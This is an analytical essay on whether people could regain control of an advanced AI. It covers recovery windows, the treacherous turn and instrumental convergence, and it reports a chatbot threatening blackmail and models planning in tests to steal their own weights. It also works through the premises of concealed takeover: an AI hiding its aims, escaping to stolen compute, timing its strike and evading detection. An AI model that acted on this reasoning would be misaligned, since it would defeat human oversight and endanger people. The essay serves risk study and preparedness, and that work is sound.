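# Could Humans Stop an Advanced AI After Losing Control of It?

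## What it means to stop an AI in time

In AI safety, loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people can regain it only at enormous cost, or not at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were writing when computers were new. Most research on the subject is about preventing loss of control by building systems that behave as intended. If prevention failed, people would have to notice the problem, settle on a response and carry it out before it was too late, and researchers disagree about whether they would have time. Some expect a recovery window, a period after the loss of control in which people could still undo it, because AI depends on chips, electricity and human labour. Others expect no window, because a capable system would conceal what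 it was doing until it was ready, or would act faster than people could respond.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. This hardware, known as compute, is mainly specialised chips, together with the data centres and power supply that support them. A model on its own only responds to prompts. An agent is a model that people have set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line, often with nobody watching each step. Loss of control is mostly a worry about agents, because they take actions in the world that people might fail to stop.

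### Costly or impossible

Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, define loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". The wording about getting control back is fairly new. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) records that the 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which still appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and in the 2026 safety report's own glossary. The older phrase describes whether people can see a way to regain control, while the newer one describes whether they can actually do it, and groups cases where they could with cases where they couldn't.

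Other definitions treat recovery differently or leave it out. The definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, mentions only human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. They found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat loss of control as necessarily irreversible, while the 2025 safety report and several other texts suggest that recovery may be extremely difficult or impossible. They proposed a scale with three levels. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to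 contain, but people can still manage it, perhaps with great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction.

The 2026 definition of losing control is stricter than everyday usage. Suppose an agent ignores its instructions on Monday and starts copying files unrelated to its task, and on Tuesday its operator switches it off with little effort or loss. That agent is a rogue AI because it acted outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. But nobody lost control under the definition, because regaining it was easy. Incidents like this are still evidence of how quickly people notice and react.

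*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its taxonomy on the distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible, because they call for different preparation. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a response plan, which may be worth having even if it is terrible. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only work worth doing is to change the world beforehand so that regaining control becomes possible, though still costly.

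The two words can also describe the same incident at different times. On the fifth day, people might be able to stop a system only by shutting down a country's data centres, and by the fiftieth day they might have no way to stop it. Recovery would have gone from extremely costly to impossible. The disagreement over whether humans could stop an advanced AI after losing control of it is therefore largely about whether the costly phase exists, and whether it lasts long enough for anyone to act.

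### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment when that phase ends. The best-known statement of the idea in AI safety is *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It argues that the date that matters is the one on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, and that this might happen years before an AI visibly holds power.

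The essay gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman agent that is still contained, but nobody knows how to make its goals match human ones, and rival developers are about to build their own. There is no time to persuade the rivals, so someone will release such a system. The conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, weak, narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

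No AI has seized anything yet in any of these cases, and two of them don't require any single system to have gone rogue. Kokotajlo's idea therefore covers more than stopping one runaway system, but it also applies to that problem, because visible harm is a poor guide to how much time is left to act. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, whose effects lag so far behind their causes that people could pass the point of no return long before the worst arrives.

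A good objection to all this is that a point of no return describes a planner's options, not a feature of the world. The last moment to stop a train before a collapsed bridge, for example, depends on its brakes. Better brakes move that moment closer to the bridge, even though the track, the bridge and the train's speed are unchanged. Similarly, a historian could date an AI takeover if one happened, but could date the moment it became unavoidable only after specifying who was trying to avoid it and what they were able and willing to do. Even then, there is little reason to expect a single clear date, since people usually lose influence gradually.

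Kokotajlo had already conceded part of this objection in his essay. The definition refers to a "we" whose influence could shrink, and the closing lines allow that the loss might be gradual and might already have begun. The rest of the objection seems right, but it only means that a claim about the point of no return is incomplete until it specifies who would stop the AI and how. For example, a government that can cut power to the building has a later deadline than a company that can revoke an agent's passwords. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from the theory of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They argue that control comes in degrees and always belongs to a particular person or group, so one group may have lost it while another still has it.

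### The timing test

Chin and colleagues also say that being in control depends partly on a working loop of three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. A delay at any stage can break the loop. The signs people watch may lag behind events, the people in charge may freeze, or the intervention may come at the wrong moment. For AI emergencies, Gruetzemacher gives a similar sequence of detection, verification, response, and recovery, adapted from the standard American guidance on computer security incidents.

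These stages yield a simple test. People have a recovery window only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time the system needs to become unstoppable.

The time needed to stop an AI and the time available both start when the system first acts outside anyone's control. Detection ends when someone able to act learns of the loss of control. Deciding includes checking that the alarm is real and finding out who has the authority to respond. Execution ends with containment, when the system can no longer act freely or spread. Gruetzemacher counts a system as contained even if copies of it survive somewhere. The time available ends at the point of no return, which depends on who is trying to stop the system and by what means.

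Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes 7 days, the decision 2 and execution 1, so people need 10 days in all. If the system needs 30 days to become unstoppable, they succeed with 20 days to spare. If it needs only 3 days, they finish 7 days too late. More importantly, the system becomes unstoppable 4 days before anyone knows there is a problem. The table varies the time people need, again with invented figures.

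| Detect | Decide | Execute | Total | If the system needs 30 days | If the system needs 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2 days | 1 day | 10 days | 20 days to spare | 7 days late |
| 7 days | 2 days | 1 hour | about 9 days | about 21 days to spare | about 6 days late |
| 1 day | 2 days | 1 day | 4 days | 26 days to spare | 1 day late |
| 1 day | half a day | 1 day | 2.5 days | 27.5 days to spare | half a day to spare |

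Cutting execution from a day to an hour barely helps here, although it is a large engineering achievement. Even if people decided immediately and the off switch worked instantly, they would stop the fast system 4 days too late, because detection alone takes 7 days. Faster detection helps far more, but it isn't enough by itself. The decision takes 2 days and execution takes 1, which uses up all 3 available days even if people notice the problem immediately. People stop the system in time only in the last row, which requires improvement at two stages.

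This arithmetic is simple, but people often skip it and ask only whether an off switch exists. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found that the safety frameworks AI companies had published set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, the decision is delayed because people have to argue about whether the incident is an emergency before they can discuss what to do.

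One way to shorten that stage is to decide in advance. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and proposes automatic circuit-breakers for those that arise by accident, modeled on the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. A circuit-breaker brings the decision time close to zero, but it works only if it is set to detect the right thing.

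The test is a simplification because it treats the four times as fixed and separate, when they can change and affect one another. An operator who cuts an agent's internet connection while still checking the alarm may slow the system down, which gives humans more time before it becomes unstoppable. Preparation can do the same on a larger scale. Gruetzemacher, for example, suggests giving energy infrastructure physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate. However, a system that hides its activity takes longer to detect, and more capable systems may need less time to become unstoppable. Some evidence about the real values comes from the measured pace of AI progress, and some from how long the rogue agents of 2026 ran before anyone stopped them.

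### Where the system runs, and who depends on it

The same test gives different answers depending on where the system is and how much people need it. Three situations are worth keeping apart.

In the simplest case, the system runs on hardware its operators control, such as a company's own data centre. If copies of a model are running there without authorisation, that is already a rogue deployment, but the company still controls the machines. Its staff can revoke the system's access, delete the copies or, if all else fails, turn off the power, which may take minutes. Detecting the problem is harder, because a company can own a machine without knowing what is happening on it. As Somani and colleagues point out, detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little checking by outsiders, and a model may behave differently under test than in use.

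Stopping an AI becomes harder once copies run on machines that the operators do not control. The AI could copy its own weights to other computers and run there, which is called self-replication. Thieves could also steal the weights, or a developer could publish them, as the makers of open-weight models do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as a possible route to loss of control. Switching off the original does not stop the copies. Somebody has to find the machines, which may belong to strangers in several countries, and then get the owners to cooperate or act without them. This work has no obvious end. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that a contained system leaves dormant clones on scattered devices, in which case lifting the emergency measures too early would bring the emergency back.

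In the remaining situation, people know where the system is and have a working switch, but they depend on the system too much to use it. For example, an AI might have run a country's payments and hospital logistics for ten years, and the staff who once did the work might have retired. Shutting it down would take an hour, and shortages would begin the next day. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for the broad version of this situation, in which widespread reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control. They distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. Gruetzemacher lists such over-dependence among accidental losses of control, including the case where people cannot collectively decide to turn the systems off.

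When people depend on an AI, they could detect a problem quickly and be able to shut the system down quickly, yet still fail to stop it in time because they never decide to. This is also the case where "extremely costly" and "impossible" are hardest to tell apart. The AI would stop if someone shut it down, but each further year of dependence increases the harm that doing so would cause.

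## Arguments that there would be no chance to recover

People might be too slow to stop a machine even if it did nothing to resist them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that with a fast enough machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared people supervising such a machine to a driver who hits a wall before he can react to seeing it. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener likened the owner's lack of timely information to ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

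In Wiener's example, the owner notices the problem too late to stop the machine, even though the machine isn't hostile. Other writers argued that humans could also lose the chance to recover if an AI improved so quickly that it outgrew every means of stopping it, or if it hid its aims until those means no longer worked.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could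 design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes this condition in full. Good was relying on the machine to help people control it, which wouldn't work if the machine weren't docile.

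The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how fast it would happen, and one that took a century would leave plenty of time to respond. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds at which AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so people could pass laws and build institutions while it happened. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. In that case, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

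His reasoning depends on what he called crossover, the point when the AI takes over from people most of the work of improving it. After that, each improvement helps to produce the next. The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, broke the argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and said she didn't think it held. The step she found most controversial was that human-level AI would either improve explosively straight away or already be close to crossover.

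She used Google to show how weak such a loop can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The loop becomes powerful only when a project's own output makes up most of what it needs to improve. An AI that can write code and run experiments is much closer to that point than a search engine, but to know how close, we would need measurements of AI research, which Good's argument doesn't provide.

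### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's other argument is that a dangerous AI could conceal the danger during testing. In an excerpt from the same book, he imagines years of progress with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into traffic and a military drone firing on civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, which does make them safer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom concludes that more intelligence makes a dumb AI safer but a smart one more dangerous.

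Nick Bostrom described what he called the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates only while it is weak. In his scenario, once the AI is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its own aims.

In the familiar version of this idea, an AI behaves well to gain strength. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "strategic betrayal" in *Scheming AIs* (2023). But Bostrom warned against interpreting the idea so narrowly. An AI that expected its developers to replace it with a new system with similar goals would have no need to protect itself. It might even malfunction on purpose to teach the developers a false lesson that led them to trust its successor more.

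He also described a version in which the AI has no hidden plan at first. Suppose its goal is to make a project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a similar change in an agent that trades with others only until it can take what it wants by force. An inspector who could read all of such an AI's thoughts before the idea first occurred to it would find no plot.

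### Five premises

These texts can be combined into an argument that people would have no chance to recover. It starts with a capable AI whose aims already conflict with human ones.

1. The AI gains from avoiding shutdown.
2. It can foresee how people would react if they knew its aims.
3. It hides those aims while it is weak.
4. It acts openly only when it expects to win.
5. It then acts faster than people can respond.

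If all five hold, people discover the danger only when they can no longer do anything about it. But the premises aren't equally secure.

Premise 1 rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their models internally, gives the examples of writing a novel, climbing a mountain and starting a company, which all need resources, information, time and freedom from interruption. The report stresses that this reasoning applies even if an AI does not "want" power or "fear" shutdown.

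The premise that an AI would gain from its own survival is plausible for an AI with long-range aims. It is weaker for one whose only goal is to finish a ten-minute task, since surviving beyond the task would add little. The premise is also slightly misstated, as Bostrom's example of an AI with a like-minded successor shows. The AI gains from the continued pursuit of its goal, which may not require its own survival. Misbehaviour in existing systems doesn't settle the question either. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, and consider it unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour.

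Premise 2 can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, the AI only has to predict that people would shut it down or retrain it if they learned its aims. That takes little insight, because people have written about it at length. On the stronger reading, the AI has to predict whether a particular plan would succeed against companies, armies and governments that had never faced such an attack. Wiener noticed a related problem with machines that might one day direct a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. An AI planning a takeover would have the same trouble getting practice.

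Premise 3 requires an AI to foresee only a simple consequence of revealing misaligned aims. Carlsmith points out that people who detect such aims will often shut the AI down or modify it, and either could prevent it from achieving those aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes early disclosure as self-defeating for the same reason. It also argues that current systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn, including deception, an understanding of their own circumstances and strategic planning.

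*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce something like a treacherous turn with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers built a simple environment where a signal or another agent stood in for the human observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would earn more reward by making such a turn. No agent developed the behaviour on its own, but this is only mildly reassuring because the agents were far simpler than a general-purpose AI. The team could easily train agents to do it, either by planting examples in the training data or by having the agent imitate the behaviour. This shows that a network can learn to behave this way, and that a person could deliberately train it to.

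Premise 4 requires patience and the hard kind of foresight. It is the least secure of the five premises, and most of the good objections are to it.

Premise 5 doesn't require a fast takeoff, although a fast takeoff would make it more likely. An AI could improve slowly and still carry out its final attack too quickly for anyone to respond, just as an army can prepare for ten years and capture a city in one night.

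### What it would take to win

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A treacherous turn by an AI with such an advantage would leave humans no chance to recover, because every attempt to stop it would fail.

It is hard to estimate how large a lead this takes. One estimate debated in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement was too strong, because controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and an AI could steal resources instead of earning them.

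The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise, to the equivalent of $10 trillion, would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A developer with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredth of those increases, so this obstacle shrinks as AI companies grow. Christiano also argued that theft works only if the AI is better at it than everyone else, and that governments would probably confiscate a dominant company's assets before the company could seize theirs. He agreed that a very fast rise in capabilities would produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such rapid change. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* similarly identifies a takeoff of days or even hours as the main support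 for Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence could gain such an advantage.

One participant cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from disease and from large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo later replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side and ending up in charge. That seems right, and it weakens any estimate that compares only the AI's own resources with everyone else's. However, the AI's success would then depend on keeping its allies loyal, which it might fail to do.

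### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage that Steven Adler quotes in his review, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

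Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates the point with three historical failures. In one, the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had made it able to receive software updates from Earth in case of trouble. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The means of recovery was part of the system that failed, and an off switch would have the same weakness if it depended on software an AI could alter.

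Yudkowsky's second case is the Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993 after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably built up in its pipes and exploded. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months in space. Yudkowsky expects that tests on a weak AI will likewise not fully reproduce the conditions of relying on a powerful one.

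The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against a German invasion. French planners expected an attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. Germany got through fast enough to defeat them. France saw the invasion but learned what was wrong with its plan too late to correct it.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay restates all this as a problem in control theory, in which a system fails when it drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. Viking could no longer receive corrections, nobody detected the Mars Observer's drift, and France misjudged the speed of both the attack and its own response. This is close to the timing test, and it shows why people can get only one try even when events unfold gradually.

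The main objection is that people can learn from failures that don't kill them. Other commenters quote Christiano, who expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error, and the AI researcher Sam Marks, who suggests that AIs may attempt deception before they are good at it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replies that the question is whether people will learn enough, just as a painter can make money from sales and still not cover the rent. That's a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how much people will learn, and the historical examples can't show this for AI. The legal publication Lawfare, in a review of the book, also treats the difficulty of alignment and the success of a takeover as unsettled.

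Having only one try doesn't determine the odds, either. Another commenter notes that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. An AI attempting a takeover would face the same difficulty as its opponents, because it would be trying something new and might not get a second chance. Its advantage is that it may be able to choose when to act, as premise 4 assumes.

### Hard to unplug without any intent

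The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a visit to Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked its author that question. It answers without mentioning an AI's motives, by listing six properties that make any system hard to shut down. The author calls this difficulty "un-unpluggability".

People may not act in time if a system gains power quickly, or if they don't notice its power or its harmful effects until too late. Early detection can help make up for a threat's speed, since a meteorite is easier to deal with if astronomers see it while it is far away. A quick response can also make up for late detection, as when a person survives a flash flood they didn't foresee by moving quickly.

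Systems built to withstand failures take more work to shut down. Software engineers try to avoid any single point of failure, so that a service keeps running even if someone cuts the power to some of its machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems run across many computers, so pulling one plug would not stop them. Redundancy protects a system against losing some of its machines, but an owner who controls all of them can still switch them all off.

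Copies of an advanced AI can spread beyond its owner's machines, where the owner can no longer stop them. Anything that reinvests its gains or copies itself tends to grow exponentially until it runs short of resources, so it may be barely noticeable for a long time and then spread widely very quickly. Software is easy to copy, and people may do the copying themselves because they find the system useful.

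The remaining properties are dependence and defence. Anyone who would suffer from a shutdown has a reason to prevent it, so the author asks who "we" are when we propose to unplug something. The author expects the earliest difficulties to come from such attachments, including emotional dependence on AI companions and concern for their welfare, which the author considers misplaced. Defence includes weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection, so a company's lawyers could help keep a dangerous system running.

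Commercial incentives are enough to produce several of these properties. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on their book's website, that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the point to governments, which compete to develop AI for its economic and strategic benefits. It argues that even without a deliberate power grab, AI could acquire influence that people would struggle to take back.

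This argument does not depend on premises 1 to 4. An AI with no interest in its own survival could still be fast, widely copied and supported by people who want to keep it. But by itself the argument rarely shows that recovery would be impossible. People who depend on a system may accept losing it if the alternative is bad enough, and preparation can reduce the harm from losing it. The argument therefore mainly supports the "extremely costly" half of the definition of loss of control. It supports the "impossible" half only if the system grows too quickly for any response to work, or if its defenders are strong enough to block a shutdown.

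### Striking too soon

An AI that waits for the right moment to attack has to judge that moment correctly, and early AIs may be bad at this. Suppose that several hidden AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The right answer is 5, and their independent estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1 year. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. On average, that estimate is about 4.2 years with 3 AIs, 3.5 with 10, and 2.5 with 100. The first attacker therefore tends to be less prepared when there are more AIs, even though their estimates are right on average. Its failure would alert people to the others.

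If this is right, premise 4 is false for at least one AI, because that AI acts when it cannot win. The hard version of premise 2 is then false too. Premises 1, 3 and 5 can all still be true. For example, a hundred AIs might hide their aims perfectly until one misjudged its chances of winning and acted.

The calculation depends heavily on the estimates being independent, but copies of the same model would probably make similar mistakes. If all 100 shared a single error, they would behave like one AI, and their first attack would be as likely to come late as early. A fast takeoff would also weaken the objection, since little time would pass between an AI too weak to try and one strong enough to succeed.

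Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may cause disasters. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy first attempt. They say any disaster people survived would probably involve a much weaker system, and people might not treat it as a reason to stop building superintelligence. With this answer, they give up premise 4 for weak AIs and rely on a separate claim about how people respond to warning shots. A premature strike would still give people a chance to recover, though they could fail to use it.

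In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that the United States would have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI that wasn't risk-averse might accept it. Such an AI is frightening, but it is also more likely to attack before it is ready.

### No time to wait

Premise 1 creates another problem for premise 4. If an AI gains from avoiding shutdown, it also loses if it waits until its developer replaces it.

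When developers replace AIs frequently, an AI has less reason to wait before trying to take control. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of winning if it acts today and an 80% chance if it acts in a year. If there is a 50% chance that its developer will replace it during that year, waiting gives it a 40% chance of winning overall, so it does better to wait. If the chance of replacement is 95%, waiting gives it only a 4% chance, so it does better to act today, despite a 90% chance of failure.

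The best reply to the argument that an AI would have reason to act early, before it is replaced, is Bostrom's idea of a like-minded successor. An AI that expected the next model to pursue the same goal could let its developers replace it without losing anything it cared about. But the goal would have to survive into a new system with different training, and the AI would have to be confident of that. An AI that was unsure of its successor's goals would still have reason to act early.

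Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could instead escape before anyone noticed, without having to defeat anybody first, and run on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. It would then no longer face a deadline set by its developer's plans to replace it. But people might detect the escape, and the AI would have to attempt it while still relatively weak. So the prospect of replacement may force an AI either to stop waiting or to risk detection by escaping.

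### Rivals and repeated concealment

Other AIs might expose the plot even if people couldn't. In a 2007 talk that a participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion transcribed, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a society of humans and many AIs under a shared constitution. He said people might be too slow to monitor AIs, but AIs could monitor one another if each had an interest in stopping violations.

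Rival AIs could weaken premise 3, because hiding from another AI may be harder than hiding from people. They could also weaken premise 4, because the leading AI would have to defeat them as well. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not enough for dominance. Even an AI that could hack into a rival would need time to gain full control, and the rival might respond or warn someone in the meantime.

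This objection assumes that rival AIs would be on humanity's side, and they may not be. An AI with hidden aims might bargain with another AI rather than expose it, and copies of one model may share aims and blind spots. Yudkowsky compares the hope that rivals will cancel each other out to a French plan to save France by having Russia invade Germany. The plan might help, but it wouldn't remove the underlying danger. The objection is strongest when the monitors differ from the AI they watch and people have good reason to trust them.

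A hidden AI would also have to stay hidden. If people have a 1% chance of discovering it each week, and the weeks are independent, it has about a 35% chance of staying hidden for two years. If the weekly chance is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance. Knowing that the AI has to succeed every time is therefore of little use unless we also know how hard each success is. The weeks might not be independent, because an AI that learned to recognise tests could lower its risk in all of them at once.

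If detection succeeds, premise 3 is false for that AI, but the other premises are unaffected, and an AI that knew it had been discovered might act immediately. Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies explained away tests in which models planned to steal their own weights, for example by blaming artificial test conditions. Better detection would also miss Bostrom's AI with the sponsor, which has nothing to hide until it discovers a more extreme way to reach its goal. But because that AI hasn't been preparing in secret, it must either be strong enough to win when it makes that discovery or start concealing its plan then.

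### Speed and concealment

People could lose the chance to recover because an AI hides its preparations for long enough or because it becomes unstoppable too quickly. Suppose an AI needs 104 weeks of covert preparation to become unstoppable, and people need one week to decide on a response and carry it out, so they have to discover the problem within 103 weeks. If the AI stays hidden for longer, they fail despite a slow takeoff and an efficient response. Now suppose people detect an AI immediately but need three days to act. If it becomes unstoppable in one day, they fail even though it hid nothing. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a broader version of this speed problem, in which rapid progress forces human institutions to make decisions much faster than they were designed to.

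| Conclusion | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Does it need concealment? |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour later | No | No, because the AI's strategy may change as it grows stronger |
| People discover a long-prepared takeover too late | No | Yes, or a failure to notice what was visible |
| People see the danger at once and still can't respond in time | No, a fast final attack is enough | No |
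| One small project gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world | Usually | No, although surprise helps |
| People get only one try | No | No, but failure has to be irreversible |
| People find an AI too useful to shut down | No | No |

A slower takeoff would therefore leave several of these dangers in place, but it would allow more time for premature attacks, for discoveries and for rivals to catch up. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how much that helps. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, one commenter thought an AI takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became obviously superintelligent. Another replied that predictions about such a period deserve little confidence, and asked whether people would do better to prepare for it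 or to work towards a pause.

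## Arguments that dependence on the physical world gives people time

An AI that has escaped human control still runs on machines that somebody has to power, cool and repair. If people do this work, they can refuse to continue, and the AI needs them until it has replaced them. Replacing them would take robots, mines and factories, which are much slower to build than software is to copy. So even an AI that improved very quickly might have to wait for these to be built, and people could use that time to regain control.

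This argument holds only if the AI depends on people for something it can't quickly replace, and if people are able and willing to withhold it. The evidence for the first condition is good, but the second is much less certain.

### What an AI needs to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to survive: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Data centres house the chips, and networks connect copies of the AI to each other and to the outside world. Factories make spare parts, and robots do the physical work that people would otherwise do. He argues that an AI operating worldwide needs all five, but that some of them might be enough for an AI to survive in one region. For example, a copy on one computer with its own solar panel could run without a network or a factory until something broke.

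Some of these losses would affect an AI much sooner than others. A data centre stops when its power fails and its backup supply runs out. But if every chip factory closed, the existing chips would keep working for years. If a tenth of them failed each year, to use an invented figure, about 59% would still work after five years. Closing the factories would therefore stop an AI from growing long before it stopped the AI from running.

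Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence what AIs would need to do without people. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Just to keep running, it would need large numbers of robots to maintain its power supply, its chips and the buildings that house them. It could run more copies by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. It might also have to cope with pollution from its own industry or a geomagnetic storm.

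AI is a long way from doing without humans today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how long this dependence would last. Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee didn't dispute it. She said she didn't know the real number and wanted to see a detailed map of the whole chain of production.

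### A few suppliers

People have more leverage over an AI if it depends on only a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Cotra called TSMC the bottleneck because even companies that design their own chips, such as Google, need someone to manufacture them. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A few technology companies also run most of the largest data centres. A government that wanted to restrict compute could therefore start with a short list of companies.

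Some of this leverage comes from knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. An AI that got rid of these workers would have the same problem. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

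However, controlling chip factories mainly means controlling the supply of future chips. It would do little against an AI that could achieve its aims with the chips already in use, or that had spread to ordinary computers outside the large data centres. Concentration could also help the AI, because it would have only a few important companies to deceive, hack or win over.

### The difficulty of killing everyone

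In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied how AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to prove that hypothesis wrong. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

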